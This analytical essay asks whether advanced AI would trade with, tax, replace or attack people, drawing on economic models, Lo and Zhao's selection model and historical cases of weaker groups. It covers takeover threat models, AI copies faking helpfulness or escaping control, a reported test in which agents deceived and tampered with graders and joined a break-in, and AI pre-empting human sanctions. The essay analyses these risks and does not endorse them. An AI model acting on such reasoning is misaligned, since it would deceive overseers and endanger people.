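Thompson expects human output to remain valuable because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less than the other party does by spending time on it. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing to produce either 100 kilograms of zinc or 1,000 units of engineering. It gives up 10 units of engineering for each kilogram of zinc it makes. A person can use a day to produce either 1 kilogram of zinc or 0.1 units of engineering, so the person gives up only 0.1 units per kilogram. The AI is far better at both jobs, but it still gains by leaving the zinc to people and doing engineering instead.

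Economists use this argument to explain why a rich country gains from trading with a poor one. It holds however capable the AI becomes, as long as its computing capacity is limited and it has no better use for people's resources. If the AI could build another zinc-making machine with few resources, it could get more zinc by using those resources, without giving up any engineering.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares disputes the other assumption. He argues that an AI will stop trading with people once it can rearrange the matter in their bodies into a better trading partner, or into a drone that works without pay. He gives the example of cows, which people keep partly because nobody yet knows how to turn the material in a cow into something more useful. He thinks cow numbers might collapse if people learn to grow meat in laboratories. The number of horses fell sharply after the car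 was invented, and Soares thinks the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

Comparative advantage shows how two existing parties gain by dividing up the work, but it doesn't show that the stronger party gains by keeping the weaker one in existence. A horse on a farm with a tractor may still have a comparative advantage in pulling small carts, but the farmer will sell it if its hay costs more than its work is worth.

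However, the fact that an AI could build a better producer doesn't mean that doing so would be worth the cost. Suppose it would have to spend C once to replace people with machines, and the machines would then bring in R a year from the same resources. Replacement is worth R/(1 − δ) − C to the AI, and taxing people is worth T/(1 − δ). It gains by replacing them if

$$R - T > (1-\delta)\,C$$

Let T be 40 as before, R be 60 and C be 1,000. Replacing people would then gain the AI an extra 20 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the AI would keep them, because the one-off cost is equivalent to 100 a year. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would replace them, because the cost is equivalent to only 10 a year. So patience, which protects people from seizure in Thompson's model, makes their replacement more likely if machines can do better. A very patient AI would accept almost any one-off cost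 for a small permanent gain.

The disagreement between Thompson and Soares is largely about whether R would be greater than T. Soares seems likely to be right about a superintelligence with mature technology, since human bodies did not evolve to produce zinc. He may be wrong about an earlier period in which AI still depended on people to mine ore and repair power stations, though that dependence can fade as machines take over the work. One reader of Soares's essay objected that it leaves out people's possible value for trade and science. An AI might want to study the species that built it. But a few thousand people might be enough for that, and their usefulness would not protect the other eight billion.

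Thompson acknowledges that an AI might come to need nothing from people. He argues that it would then have little reason to steal from them, though it might still do them great harm as a side effect. He thinks people might be able to pay it to stop. This follows the economist Ronald Coase's argument that parties can bargain over such harms if a deal is cheap enough to define and enforce. Thompson adds that the greater the harm, the harder people will try to find a way to pay.

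But people who badly want to make a deal may have nothing to offer. A self-sufficient AI does not need their labour or goods. They could offer it land or minerals, but an indifferent AI that no government can punish would simply take those if they were worth collecting, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems suggest. A deal would help only if people had something that the AI wanted and could get more easily with their cooperation than by force.

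## How dependence on the weaker party can fade

In 1920, American farmers kept almost 26 million horses and mules. By 1958 they had fewer than 3.4 million, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture. Farmers had looked after the animals because they wanted the work, which is much the same reason that Thompson's patient AI looks after people. Then tractors could do that work more cheaply. The number of tractors on US farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, as Southeast AgNet (2026) reports, and for some jobs a tractor cut the operating cost per acre by up to half. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, but farmers still stopped keeping most of them. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) lists the example of horses among the most common replies to Tabarrok's argument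 that advanced AI won't make human labour worthless.

Earlier technology had not hurt horses in this way. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes the canals that spread through England from about 1750. A horse towing a boat could pull 50 times as much as a horse with a cart. Some observers therefore expected demand for horses to drop, but it held steady or grew because cheaper transport led people to send more goods. Unlike a tractor, a canal boat still needed a horse. People who get more done with AI's help are in the position of the canal horse, and they can infer little from this about what will happen once AI can do the work without them.

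Tractors first replaced the big teams that pulled heavy machines, while farmers kept using horses longer for light jobs such as planting. Farmers with a few acres of cotton or tobacco often kept a mule because they couldn't afford a tractor. In 1956, about a third of farms still worked horses or mules, but two thirds of those farms used them on fewer than ten days. Most farmers had therefore stopped depending on the animals well before they got rid of them. Csorba found that from 1948 to 1958, about 40% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms were slaughtered for animal food, mostly for dogs and cats.

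Horses are in no danger of extinction, however. The American Horse Council's *2023 Economic Impact Study* counts 6.65 million of them in the United States, more than the 1958 figure, which covers only farms. Traditional work accounts for $6.4 billion of the horse industry's economic impact, compared with more than $36 billion each for racing, recreation and competition. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) claims that no other livestock has moved from production to leisure in this way, and attributes much of this to human affection for horses. This supports Soares's view that the remaining horses exist because some people like them, and a species that people liked less might have fared worse.

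### Helping people as insurance

People have some leverage over AI that horses never had over farmers, because AI systems fail and, for now, people repair them. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on us for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026) test this idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, even an AI that needs people gains by helping them only if people favour the AIs that have helped.

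In the model, lineages of AI systems compete. A lineage is a set of copies that share the same trained model and infrastructure, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, every copy either does something useful for people or puts all its resources into making more copies. Lineages that multiply faster crowd out the others. Lo and Zhao call the useful behaviour "aligned", but the term describes only what the copies do, and nothing in the model has goals or makes plans.

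In Lo and Zhao's model, a copy that doesn't help people leaves m copies in an ordinary generation, and one that helps leaves m(1 − c), where c is the fraction by which helping reduces the number of copies left. But the copies have so much in common that a single fault can make them all fail. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI running about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem in September 2026. The model assumes that a shared failure happens with probability p in each generation.

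After a failure, each copy leaves $h_A$ new copies through self-repair. If people restore it, it leaves $h_H$ more. People restore a copy that helped them with probability $s$ and a copy that didn't with probability $1 - s$. When $s$ is 1, they restore every copy that helped and no others, and when $s$ is 0.5, they are equally likely to restore either kind.

If a share f of a lineage's copies help people, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its growth in the two kinds of generation:

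$$I(f) = p\,\log\big(h_A + h_H[fs + (1-f)(1-s)]\big) + (1-p)\,\log\big(m(1-fc)\big)$$

Suppose that each generation has a 2% chance of failure (p = 0.02) and that a helpful copy gives up 10% of its output (c = 0.10). Suppose also that there is no self-repair, people never make mistakes and each restored copy leaves one new copy. A lineage that never helps anyone grows fastest until the first failure, which wipes it out. A lineage in which 20% of copies help gives up 2% of its output in ordinary generations but comes back from a failure at a fifth of its former size. In the long run it outgrows a lineage with 10% helpful copies, which comes back at only a tenth of its former size, and one with 30%, which gives up too much in ordinary generations. Natural selection therefore favours lineages with enough helpful copies to recover well from failures, but not so many that their ordinary growth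 suffers too much.

That amount is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{1-s}{2s-1} \;-\; (1-p)\,\frac{h_A/h_H}{2s-1}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives more than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second allows for people's mistakes, which give unhelpful copies some of the same protection for nothing, and the third for self-repair, which makes human help less valuable. With these values of p and c, the first term is 0.2, so selection never favours more than a fifth of AI activity being helpful, however well people choose.

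### How accurate people would have to be

Setting f* to zero gives the lowest accuracy at which any helpful behaviour can survive:

$$s_{\min} = \frac{(1-p)\,c\,(1 + h_A/h_H) + p}{(1-p)\,c + 2p} = \frac{0.098 + 0.02}{0.098 + 0.04} \approx 0.855$$

Even if AI systems can't repair themselves at all, people have to restore the right copies about 86% of the time to keep selection from removing helpful behaviour completely.

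Lo and Zhao then ask how much helpful behaviour people need. They assume that the human population grows in each human generation at the rate

$$\gamma + \Lambda(\nu)\,\big[f\beta_+ - (1-f)\beta_-\big]$$

Here γ is the growth rate without AI, $\beta_+$ is the benefit of helpful AI activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm from the rest. The function Λ(ν) measures how strongly AI affects people. It rises with ν, the number of AI copies per person, towards a limit of $\Lambda_\infty$. For human numbers not to fall when AI copies vastly outnumber people, the helpful share has to be at least

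$$f_{\text{req}} = \frac{\beta_- - \gamma/\Lambda_\infty}{\beta_+ + \beta_-}$$

If the effect of AI has no upper limit, $\gamma/\Lambda_\infty$ is zero, and the required share is a tenth only if helpful activity does nine times as much good as other activity does harm. If the good and the harm were equal, half of all activity would have to be helpful, but the maximum is a fifth, so even perfect accuracy wouldn't be enough. A limit on AI's effect would lower the requirement.

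The accuracy people need depends on the margin d by which the maximum share, p/c, exceeds the required share. If the required share is a tenth, d is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the accuracy needed is

$$s_{\text{req}} = \frac{d + (1-p)\,(1 + h_A/h_H)}{2d + (1-p)} = \frac{0.1 + 0.98}{0.2 + 0.98} \approx 0.915$$

or about 92%. If people choose correctly 90% of the time, just under 8% of AI activity is helpful. Selection then preserves some alignment, but less than people need. This gap is the most important result in the paper, because an observer who saw AI systems still doing useful things for people might conclude that all was well.

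If AI can also outgrow people without any human help, Lo and Zhao prove that both populations keep growing when f* is above the required share, and that the human population falls towards zero when f* is below it. AI can do this only if it has some ability to repair itself, and self-repair raises the accuracy that people need. With the same values of p and c, the two formulas give:

| Self-repair as a share of human repair capacity | Accuracy needed for any helpful behaviour | Accuracy needed for a tenth of activity to be helpful |
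|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| 5% | 89.1% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 92.6% | 99.8% |
| 15% | 96.2% | Impossible |
| 20% | 99.7% | Impossible |

Still assuming no self-repair, Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. The selected share exceeded the required share in only 2.4% of them. The ranges were guesses, and widening or shifting four of them together raised the figure to 99.7%, so the 2.4% isn't an estimate of humanity's chances.

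People would do much better by rewarding helpful copies all the time instead of only after failures. Let B be the reward as a fraction of a copy's ordinary output. If (2s − 1)B is at least c, helping pays in every generation and selection favours lineages that always help. With 92% accuracy and a cost of 0.10, a reward of 12% is enough. But Lo and Zhao hold the reward constant as AI multiplies. The total bill would grow with the number of copies, and people might not be able to pay it once AI produced most of the world's wealth.

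### How the arrangement breaks down

An AI lineage could spend resources on learning to repair itself instead of on helping people. Suppose each unit of output invested in self-repair gives it ζ units of repair after a failure. A unit spent on helping people gives it (2s − 1)$h_H$/c units of extra restoration, which is 8.4 if accuracy is 92% and $h_H$ is 1. As long as ζ is below 8.4, selection favours helping people and no investment in self-repair. Once ζ passes 8.4, the helpful share drops directly from about 11% to zero. An improvement in repair technology could therefore end the arrangement abruptly, with no earlier decline in helpfulness as a warning.

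AI numbers could also outgrow human help without any new technology. If people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, each copy gets less of it as copies multiply. Suppose people always choose correctly and self-repair starts at 1% of what people provide for each copy. The helpful share then starts at about 19%, falls to about 10% after a tenfold increase in AI numbers, and reaches zero after a 21-fold increase. Whether help is spread thinner in this way depends on the kind of repair AI needs. A technician replacing a burnt-out chip in one data centre can't be in another, but one software patch can fix every copy at once.

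The third weakness is that people have to make an effort to find out which AI systems have really been helpful, but even those who make no effort benefit from the result. If careful people always choose correctly and the rest choose at random, 71% of people have to be careful for overall accuracy to reach 85.5%. Lo and Zhao treat carefulness as an inherited trait that slightly slows the population growth of those who have it. If the benefits are shared equally, careful people eventually disappear. If careful people get some extra benefit, the trait can spread, but only once enough people have it, because AI has no incentive to help until then.

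Free riding seems to be the easiest of these problems to solve. Few passengers inspect their own aircraft, but their taxes and fares fund inspectors, and a government could fund the evaluation of AI in the same way. The model doesn't include such institutions, but it shows why leaving evaluation to individual customers would probably fail.

### If AI can't do without people

Lo and Zhao prove that AI can't drive the human population to zero if it has no ability to repair itself, its human repairers become less effective as their numbers fall, and its effect on people is limited. In one of their simulations, 20% of AI activity was helpful, but people needed 32% to keep their population from shrinking, so their numbers fell as AI spread. With fewer people to make repairs, each failure destroyed more of the AI population until AI collapsed. The human population recovered, and then AI began to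 grow again.

This safety is weak because the proof rules out a decline to zero but not to a few thousand people, and a real population that small might never recover. The guarantee also fails if there is even a little self-repair.

When AI could repair itself, the outcome sometimes depended on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, and in 52% of them the human population grew fast enough to make AI sufficiently helpful within ten human generations. In one of these, five shared failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. In another simulation, there was only one early failure, AI spread quickly, and the human population declined towards zero. Several early AI failures could therefore benefit people in the long term.

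### Alignment that control had established

People now not only repair AI systems but also decide which ones to copy, and can refuse to copy any that seem unhelpful. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes part of the output of any copy judged unhelpful. They suppose that people misjudge 10% of copies, and that helping reduces output by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15% and escaping control by 20%. Honest helpfulness then yields the most output only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, copies do better by ignoring the rules. Above it, they do better by faking helpfulness, because honest copies are sometimes penalized by mistake and successful fakes never are.

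There is some evidence that AI systems will try to fool whoever grades them. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, deceiving or tampering with the grading system. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Even if control does produce honest helpfulness, the behaviour may not outlast it. Once control ends, the mix of lineages moves towards whatever the remaining incentives favour. Suppose people restore copies at random, helping costs 5% and there are 50 AI generations in each human one. A lineage that always helps then shrinks, relative to one that never does, by a factor of about

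$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

in a single human generation. The overall change can still be slow if control left few unhelpful copies. In simulations with three different sets of values, at least 87% of AI activity was still helpful on average during the first human generation after control ended. In one of the three, the share was heading for 20%, well below the third that people needed. Coming close to the final level typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, so good behaviour in the first decades would have been poor evidence that it would last.

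Control could have a lasting effect if it eliminated every unhelpful lineage. The population's helpfulness would then settle no lower than that of the least helpful surviving lineage, unless a less helpful one appeared later.

### How far to trust the model

The insurance argument works only if copies in the same lineage act independently, so that some help people while others don't. But copies of one AI model tend to behave alike. Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case, in which all copies in a lineage do the same thing in each generation. Selection then favours either always helping or never helping. With p at 0.02, c at 0.10 and no self-repair, by their formula, people need about 99.4% accuracy, instead of 86%, for a lineage to help. If they achieved that, the lineage would always help.

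The equation for human growth is what economists call a reduced form, meaning that it includes the effect of AI activity on human numbers but not how that effect comes about. It contains no wages, food prices or land, so it can't show whether people would starve, have fewer children or lose a war. It also counts any AI activity that doesn't help people as harmful. If most AI activity had no effect on people, perhaps because there was little niche overlap, people would need much less help.

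The model also replaces deliberate choice with selection. Companies choose which AI systems to build and copy, and can change those choices within a week. A capable AI might plan ahead too. It could help people until it was able to repair itself and then stop, which would make the arrangement less safe than in the model. Or its training might have led it to care about people, and it could keep helping them even when that left it worse off. Selection would work against such an AI only if its competitors grew faster.

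Lo and Zhao did not fit their model to data. Nobody has recorded the kind of shared failure they describe, so the true value of p is unknown. The ratio p/c also changes with the length of a generation, which is partly a matter of definition. They call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, so it would be a mistake to treat 86% or 92% as a target. Their claim that the required accuracy rises as AI gets better at repairing itself is more plausible, because it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

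### A more hopeful model

In *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, Chakraborty (2026) asks what would keep a mutually beneficial relationship between people and AI stable. People supply AI with energy, data, maintenance and legal permission, and AI provides memory, prediction and labour in return. Chakraborty proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which institutions keep both sides benefiting and make sure that people can reverse harmful changes.

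A simulation by Chakraborty tracks how well people are doing, how developed AI is, how strong governance is and how much conflict there is. Its coexistence index is high when the first three are high and conflict is low. The index reached 0.991 under moderate governance, compared with 0.320 under no governance and 0.352 under too much. Chakraborty also tried 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and initial governance. About 52.5% of them led to coexistence, 40.5% to domination by AI and 7% to a state in which neither side benefited much. AI was more likely to dominate when it was more developed at the start.

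The low score for heavy governance is less worrying than it looks. The index counts AI development as part of coexistence, so holding AI back lowers the score even if people are safe, and AI never dominated in that simulation. Chakraborty's proof of stability also owes a lot to its assumptions. The theory gives every state x of society a score J(x) for safety, usefulness, reversibility and room for AI to develop, minus a penalty for conflict. It then assumes that society always moves in the direction that raises this score fastest:

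$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \nabla J(x)$$

The model's design therefore prevents the score from ever falling. But a real society might well move away from coexistence if companies or AI systems gained by it, a possibility Lo and Zhao examine. Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model, not measurements of real societies. They illustrate how governance might support an exchange that both sides still want, but can't show that AI would keep wanting it.

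### Institutions that stop needing people

Dependence could also fade without any AI trying to escape human control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. People have some direct influence through voting and consumer choice, but they also have influence because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI took over these roles, people would lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their votes and purchases might come to matter less too.

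Kulveit and colleagues base their economic argument on wages. They note that about 60% of US output had gone to labour for more than a century, which is largely why ordinary people could afford to be customers. If AI did most of the work, businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A company that kept people in charge out of loyalty might lose to a competitor that didn't, and families would have less reason to pay for years of training for a job AI was about to take.

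Governments have had similar reasons to look after their populations. They invested in schools partly because they needed skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they needed willing soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders, and officers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. Automated police and armies would not refuse for that reason.

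Culture has depended on people as well. An ideology that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage it could do. Kulveit and colleagues worry that harmful ideas could spread among AI systems without needing healthy human followers.

These changes could reinforce one another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then rely on the government for their income, and it would no longer need their taxes. The companies could also spend some of their profits on lobbying against the tax. Making individual AI systems obedient wouldn't prevent any of this, because each might already be doing exactly what its owner asked.

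Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and have little say over the future. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses have outbid them for land, energy and materials. Only absolute disempowerment threatens survival directly, but people who had already lost their influence would find it harder to prevent.

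The best historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments tend to be less responsive to their people, but several of them fund generous public services, and their citizens have not generally gone hungry. The evidence that citizens lose political influence when a state stops needing their taxes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lose their livelihoods. Rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, and have to keep them loyal. A state that had automated those jobs too would depend on its people less than any government ever has.

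The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that accounts of gradual disempowerment share. If progress stalled while some essential work still required people, they would keep part of their bargaining power. How much would depend on how many people that work required. A government that needed ten thousand engineers would have reason to treat them well, but not necessarily anyone else.

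## Resistance, escape and outside protectors

A weaker party that has nothing to offer may still survive if attacking it would cost too much, like the wasps that the farmer leaves alone in his barn. Suppose an attacker wins with probability p, gains V if it wins and spends c on fighting. It expects to profit only if

$$pV > c$$

A party that would almost certainly lose a fight can therefore still be safe from attack. If an attacker has a 90% chance of gaining 100, the defender only has to make the attacker's losses from fighting exceed 90. Moving to land the attacker doesn't want lowers the value of winning (V). Moving somewhere hard to reach raises the attacker's losses (c), as does having an ally who threatens to join the fight.

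### Fighting and bargaining on the American frontier

The two sides in a lawsuit usually do better by settling than by going to trial, because settling saves lawyers' fees. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, applied the same idea to land in North America. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, settlers and a tribe each first decided whether to press a claim to the land. If both did, they could then exchange the land peacefully or fight over it.

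In simplified form, suppose that the land is worth V to the settlers and B to the tribe. The settlers would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost them $c_S$ and the tribe $c_T$. The settlers do better by buying the land at a price M if V − M is more than pV − $c_S$. The tribe does better by selling if M is more than it expects from a war, which is (1 − p)B − $c_T$. They can avoid a war if some price satisfies both conditions:

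$$(1-p)B - c_T \;<\; M \;<\; (1-p)V + c_S$$

Suppose V is 100, B is 80 and p is 0.7, and war would cost the settlers 30 and the tribe 10. Any price between 14 and 60 then leaves both sides better off than fighting. Even if the tribe were certain to lose, the settlers would gain by paying it any amount less than 30, the cost they would avoid by not fighting.

American leaders reasoned similarly when their country was young and its army small. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few intruders on Native land would cost other Americans, in taxes, a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

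Bargaining can still fail if both sides are too confident. If the settlers and the tribe each thought they had a 90% chance of winning, the settlers would offer at most 40 and the tribe would demand at least 62. According to Anderson and McChesney, Europeans tried to correct such misjudgements by shipping Native people to Europe to see its technology and the size of its population, then sending them home to tell others.

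Negotiation also takes effort, and it takes more when nobody is sure who owns the land. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, the eastern tribes were mostly farmers whose neighbours recognised their land rights, so peaceful deals were common there. On the Plains, people followed the bison herds and found it harder to enforce a claim to particular land.

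The most important change was the rise of a standing army. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* explains that before the Mexican War of the 1840s, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. A permanent army shifted the cost to taxpayers. It also employed professional soldiers whose "personal welfare increases with warfare" (Anderson and McChesney, quoted in *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*). General Sherman complained in 1866 that he couldn't see how to "make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

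In the example above, suppose that taxpayers now bear the settlers' whole cost of fighting. The most the settlers will pay falls from 60 to 30, so the possible gain from a deal shrinks from 46 to 16. If negotiating costs 20, the two sides would have made a deal before but will now fight. If the people deciding for the settlers gain 20 from a war, they will pay at most 10, which the tribe would refuse even if negotiating were free.

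The historical record fits this account. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and in 1871 Congress stopped making treaties with them. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports Anderson's estimates for the two wars that enlarged the army. The Mexican War added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25.

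The timing can't show that the army was the cause, because much else changed in the same years. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Prospectors rushed to California for gold, and in 1862 Congress approved a railway across land that Native nations had not given up. Any of these could have led to more battles, even if militias had still done the fighting.

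A treaty did not mean that a tribe had been safe or had received a fair price. The government typically paid about two cents an acre or less and charged settlers a dollar or more. In 1786 American negotiators threatened the Shawnees with war, although the Secretary of War later admitted that the country had been in no condition to fight one. A weaker party can have the power to resist but gain little from it if it doesn't know how much the other side wants to avoid a fight.

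Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, object to treating war and free exchange as the only alternatives. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, which includes threats, driving away game and spreading disease. The Indigenous group then decides how strongly to resist. After that, the settlers make an offer, and war follows if the group rejects it. The settlers use violence before the offer because it lets them pay less. In the earlier example, if the settlers first weakened the tribe so that a war would cost it 20 instead of 10, the lowest price the tribe would accept would fall from 14 to 4.

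In this model, settlers use less violence when it costs them more. They use more when resistance is costlier for the Indigenous group, or when the group has closer ties to its land and would otherwise demand a higher price for it. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo illustrate these results with historical cases but don't test them statistically. Still, the model explains how there could be much coercion on a frontier with few battles.

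Native nations that could fight well got better terms for a time, and some kept their land for decades longer than others. But the weaker side in such a bargain is usually giving up the thing it wants to keep, in this case land. To keep it, a nation would have had to threaten attackers with losses greater than the land's value to settlers, and that value rose every decade.

### Living where nobody else wants to

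In the 1830s the federal government pressed Native people in both Georgia and Michigan to move west. Only 651 of the roughly 8,000 in Michigan went, probably because the soil and climate there attracted fewer settlers. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors had found gold on part of their territory. The Cherokee took Georgia to the Supreme Court, but the army still marched them to what is now Oklahoma.

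A much larger refuge lay in the uplands between Vietnam and north-eastern India. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James Scott argues that many of the people there descended from refugees who fled taxes, slavery and conscription in the valley kingdoms. They often grew root crops in scattered plots, which were hard for tax collectors and armies to seize. Other scholars dispute how much of the population came there as refugees. By Scott's account, the hills sheltered people for centuries, until states gained access by road and air after the Second World War.

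Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 groups in ten countries that still have no lasting relationship with outsiders. They know that other people exist and choose to avoid them, often because of earlier violence. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) places 188 of the groups in South America (124 of them in Brazil), six in Asia and two in the Pacific.

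Uncontacted peoples combine escape with resistance. Many mark their paths with crossed spears or set traps to warn people away, and some attack anyone who comes too close. They could not defeat a modern state, but spears can be enough to turn back a few loggers. Survival International reports that they thrive when outsiders stay away. If so, they have kept more freedom by escaping than serfs or slaves did by being useful to the masters who controlled them.

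A refuge fails when its land becomes valuable. On the Indonesian island of Halmahera, about 500 uncontacted Hongana Manyawa live in a forest above deposits of nickel, which is used in steel and batteries. Mining companies dug up the forest despite having known about the Hongana Manyawa for at least a dozen years. According to Survival International, extraction and other profit-driven activities threaten 96% of uncontacted groups. Logging directly threatens nearly 65%, mining more than 40% and farming businesses more than 20%. Drug gangs threaten more than 30%.

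A refuge can also fail because it becomes easier to reach, even if outsiders want nothing in it. Latin America Bureau's *Survival International report* describes how a highway through the land of the Nambikwara in Brazil brought flu and measles, which killed almost all of them. The road builders only needed to cross the land. According to Survival International, disease typically kills more than 80% of a newly contacted people in the Brazilian Amazon.

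Survival International estimates that almost half of uncontacted Indigenous groups could be wiped out within ten years if current activity continues. The figure may be too high, because Survival International is a campaigning organisation and the forecast assumes nobody acts. Groups that stay hidden have little way to ask for help. PBS's *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* reports critics' view that governments neglect these peoples because they don't vote and because loggers, miners and oil companies want their land.

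### Protection from a third party

Native nations in North America long gained from the rivalry between France and Britain, since each wanted them as allies. They lost much of this advantage when France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763. The early United States still worried that they might side with another European power, which was one reason it recognised their land rights. But it also left them with only one buyer for their land, so they couldn't play buyers off against each other and prices stayed low. A 1790 law allowed land purchases only under federal treaties, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban on private purchases in 1823.

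In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal finds that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, have been especially likely to die. She counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About a third of the 200 or so states that existed at some point after 1816 had died by 2000, most of them violently. Each rival might have left the buffer alone if it could trust the other to do the same. Without that trust, each had a reason to seize the buffer first.

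The experience of the Native nations seems to conflict with this because the rivals there wanted something different. France and Britain wanted help from warriors who knew the country and could choose which side to join, so they had to offer them something in return. A rival that wants a buffer state's territory, mainly to deny it to an enemy, can take it without the inhabitants' cooperation. Competition between stronger parties therefore helps a weaker one if they need its cooperation, but can otherwise destroy it.

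Violent state death became rare after 1945. Fazal attributes this mainly to a norm against conquest, which the United States backed with its power. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out within months. Nuclear weapons and the falling profits of conquest may also have contributed, and the effects of these causes are hard to separate. The norm gives states only partial protection. Fazal notes that states which might once have annexed a country have instead overthrown its government, and in 2022 Russia annexed parts of Ukraine, although Ukraine survived as a state.

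Outsiders can protect a weaker group without an army by making it easier for the group to resist. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, an Indigenous group resists more when activists help it this way, and the settlers respond with less violence and higher payments. Their example is the military veterans who joined the protests against an oil pipeline near the Standing Rock reservation in the Dakotas. On Halmahera, one major partner withdrew from the nickel project after a campaign for the Hongana Manyawa, but the group's land is still under threat.

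### The Moriori after 1835

The Moriori had lived for centuries on the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand. They had a law against killing, which they traced to an ancestor named Nunuku, and settled quarrels with ritual fights that ended when someone drew blood. Distance protected them until European ships began to arrive, bringing sealers, disease and eventually invaders.

In late 1835, about 900 Māori from two tribes arrived on a European ship, in two voyages, armed with guns, clubs and axes. As the historian Michael King recounts in *Moriori* (1989), the first arrivals were weak from the journey, and the Moriori looked after them. When the newcomers began to claim the land, the Moriori held a council. Some younger men wanted to fight, but the elders said Nunuku's law still applied, and the council decided to offer peace and a share of the islands' resources. The invaders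 attacked before the Moriori could make the offer, killing about 300 of them and enslaving the rest.

The Moriori population fell from about 1,700 in 1835 to about 100 in 1862. After the first killings, most deaths were in captivity, from disease, harsh treatment and despair. The Moriori's usefulness as labourers may have kept some of them alive, but it did not prevent the population from collapsing.

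Resistance might have helped, since the Moriori outnumbered the invaders by nearly two to one and the first shipload was in poor condition. It might also have failed, because the Māori had guns and years of experience in war. The Moriori had nowhere to escape to on a small group of islands, and no ally close enough to intervene. Britain became their legal protector when it annexed the islands in 1842, but it did almost nothing for them for two decades, and officials didn't end the slavery until 1863.

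Most of the Moriori alive in 1835 did not survive the conquest, and when a court divided up the islands in 1870, it gave more than 97% of the land to the conquerors and their descendants. Tommy Solomon, the last person known to have only Moriori ancestors, died in 1933. The Moriori survived as a people, although many New Zealanders came to believe they had died out. Hundreds of their descendants identify as Moriori today, and in 2021 New Zealand's parliament passed a settlement of their historical claims that included an apology and NZ$18 million.

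### What people could do against AI

At present, people could badly damage an AI system. They run the power stations and the factories that make its chips, so they could carry out the sanctions in Thompson's model. But if hospitals and food deliveries came to depend on the same AI systems, switching those systems off might hurt people more than tolerating a good deal of theft. An AI that expected such a threat could also build its own power supply first.

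The ability to do damage can itself be a reason for an attack. Let T be what the stronger party gains by removing a threat. It then attacks if

$$p\,(V+T) > c$$

Suppose people own resources worth 10 to an AI, and the AI has a 90% chance of winning a war but would lose 50 by fighting it. Its expected gain from taking the resources is only 9, so it has no reason to attack for them alone. But if people might later build a rival AI, and preventing this is worth 60 to the AI, its expected gain rises to 63, which is more than it would lose. A weapon protects its owners only if it adds more to the AI's losses from fighting than to its expected gain from attacking. A weapon that the AI could destroy by surprise would be worse than none, since it would give the AI more reason to attack while adding almost nothing to its losses.

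This problem may shrink as AI becomes more powerful. In his reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano, like Redwood Research, thinks weak AIs have a stronger motive to kill people than powerful ones do. He says weak AIs might also kill people to carry out threats. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation would need far less than a trillionth of its resources to protect itself against people. People would then be too weak to deter such an AI, but it would have little reason to fear them.

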